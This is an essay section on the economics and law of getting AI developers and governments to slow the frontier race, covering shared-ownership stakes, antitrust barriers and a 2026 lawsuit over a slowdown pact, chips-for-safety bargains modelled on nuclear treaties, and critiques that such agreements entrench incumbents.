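Oil producers have long had the same problem. Owners of wells on one reservoir can combine them into a single unit and give each owner a fixed share of the oil, whichever well it comes from, so that nobody gains by pumping faster. But in 1947 the economist Joe Bain found no more than a dozen fully combined fields among some 3,000 in the United States. Owners with better wells, or better information about them, held out for larger shares. AI companies would have even less information on which to base shares,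 since engineers can at least estimate a reservoir's size.

One-way stakes already exist in AI. Google owns 13.4 percent of Anthropic, so its shareholders would gain something if Anthropic won, but nothing if OpenAI did. The stake has not visibly made Google compete less.

Economists have studied a milder version called common ownership, in which the same investment funds hold shares in all the big companies in an industry. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu estimated in 2018 that it raised American air fares by 3 to 7 percent on the average route. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone re-examined the airlines in 2022 and found no such effect. They traced the earlier result to the airlines' market shares rather than their ownership. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson found that breakfast cereal prices did not fit the theory either. So it is doubtful that small, scattered stakes soften competition much, but a rival's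 25 percent stake would be a much stronger test.

The effect of shared ownership on prices is also an imperfect guide to its effect on research. López and Vives showed in a 2019 model that shared ownership reduces research spending when companies can keep their discoveries to themselves, but can increase it when discoveries leak, because each company then benefits when its rivals learn from them. Ideas leak quickly in AI. The model covers research that lowers costs, not a contest to be first, but it gives reason to doubt that shared ownership would always slow companies down.

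### The antitrust obstacle

American law forbids much of this. The Clayton Act bans buying a company's stock if doing so may substantially lessen competition. In 1957 the Supreme Court held that the chemical company DuPont had violated the Act by acquiring a 23 percent stake in General Motors, one of its customers. The Act exempts people who buy shares purely as an investment. AI developers who swapped shares in order to compete less hard could hardly claim that exemption, and the legal case against them would get stronger the more the swap reduced competition.

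Makers of brand-name drugs have paid makers of generic copies to delay their launches, and covered the payments by charging customers high prices for longer. The Federal Trade Commission reported in 2010 that patent settlements that included a payment kept generics off the market for nearly 17 months longer, on average, than those without one. This is good evidence that sharing profits can persuade a rival to delay. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that such deals can violate antitrust law. In AI, they might also attract start-ups that hope to be paid to leave.

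In September 2026 the leading developers faced a legal obstacle to a plan that involved no payment. Altman hinted in an interview on 11 September that a joint plan to address safety risks was coming (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). It was unclear whether the plan would mean a halt or how the companies would monitor each other. The next day, Amodei published his call for a slower pace and wrote that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some of the conversations. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with his proposals within hours (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

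Six days later, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI for agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they built the complaint almost entirely from public statements. Amodei had said the companies needed a waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs treat both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, but a company that does so risks being overtaken.

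The companies may not be able to defend themselves in an antitrust case by showing that the danger is real. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the society's argument that low bids would lead to unsafe work. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought this case arguably prevents regulators from weighing safety against competition. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan.

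Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. That is plausible for shared testing methods, which needn't affect anyone's profits, but much less so for a swap of shares, which is meant to affect them.

### Offering countries access in return for safety rules

Governments can make agreements that would be illegal between companies, and they have done so over nuclear technology. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, President Eisenhower offered to share the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian technology.

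*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) modeled its proposal for the United States and its democratic allies on Eisenhower's speech. Member countries would regulate their own frontier developers and share the benefits of safe AI, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also jointly use their control over the supply of advanced chips to stop non-members from undercutting the rules.

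*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a more definite penalty. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants, would certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips.

A bargain could offer things other than chips. Researchers at GovAI, a centre that studies AI governance, distinguish between sharing resources such as computing power, access to finished AI systems, and money. The choice can determine whether a bargain makes a race safer or more dangerous. Suppose a leader is 0.4 ahead of a foreign rival with an enmity of 0.5, which allows a safety level of 0.8. If a share of the benefits halves the rival's enmity, the leader can be completely safe. But if the benefits come as chips that also bring the rival 0.3 closer, safety falls to 0.4, even with enmity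 halved.

Access to a model over the internet is safer to give, because the provider can cut it off if the recipient breaks the rules. But the recipient has to trust the provider not to cut it off during a trade dispute.

To check compliance, inspectors could start by counting chips and looking for undeclared data centres, since the largest training runs need huge numbers of chips and a lot of power. They would find it harder to tell what the chips were computing, and the number needed for a given result keeps falling as methods improve.

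Nuclear bargains have failed at similar points. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea fuel oil and two reactors if it froze its plutonium programme. Inspectors confirmed the freeze, but in 2002 American officials concluded that North Korea was secretly enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb. The deal collapsed, and North Korea tested a weapon in 2006. Still, the freeze had stopped plutonium production for about eight years, which would be a long time in AI development.

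The United States briefly had a rule that could have supported a bargain over chips. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), it put almost no restrictions on a few close allies, kept the existing ban on countries such as China and Russia, and placed most of the world in a middle group. Its conditions mainly concerned the security of chips and models, not how safely a country developed AI. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, before it took effect.

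Even a well-designed offer would work best on countries that were unlikely to win the race anyway. The main obstacle to an American slowdown is China, at least according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in September 2026 that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The United States could offer China the chips it now withholds, but that would help its closest rival catch up. Each country probably needs a payment less than it needs a way to check whether the other has slowed down.

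### A cartel of incumbents

Critics of monopoly suspect that agreements not to race would mostly protect the companies already in front. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Some on the right share this suspicion. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption want barriers that "insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

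The left's version of the objection also applies to countries. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a "strategy of control" that would keep cutting-edge AI within a small club of American allies. If the club decided who qualified for chips, poorer countries would receive some of the gains but have no say over the technology. Hertz objects to the same bargain when it is offered to citizens. India had a similar objection when it refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and barred all other members from having them.

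Defenders can reply that a safety agreement, though it holds back supply as a cartel does, need not shut out newcomers or raise prices. It could admit any developer or country that met published rules, and limit only the training of the most dangerous systems. O'Keefe's proposal partly fits this description, because its members would have to regulate their own companies and share the benefits with outsiders. An unfair bargain may also be better than none. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there would be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975, and there are nine today, although America's promises to defend its allies probably did as much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep the number down.

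The reply is weaker if the agreement doesn't bind the leaders. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required the nuclear powers only to negotiate in good faith about ending their arms race. The world had roughly 40,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty opened for signature in 1968 and more than 60,000 by the mid-1980s, nearly all of them American or Soviet.
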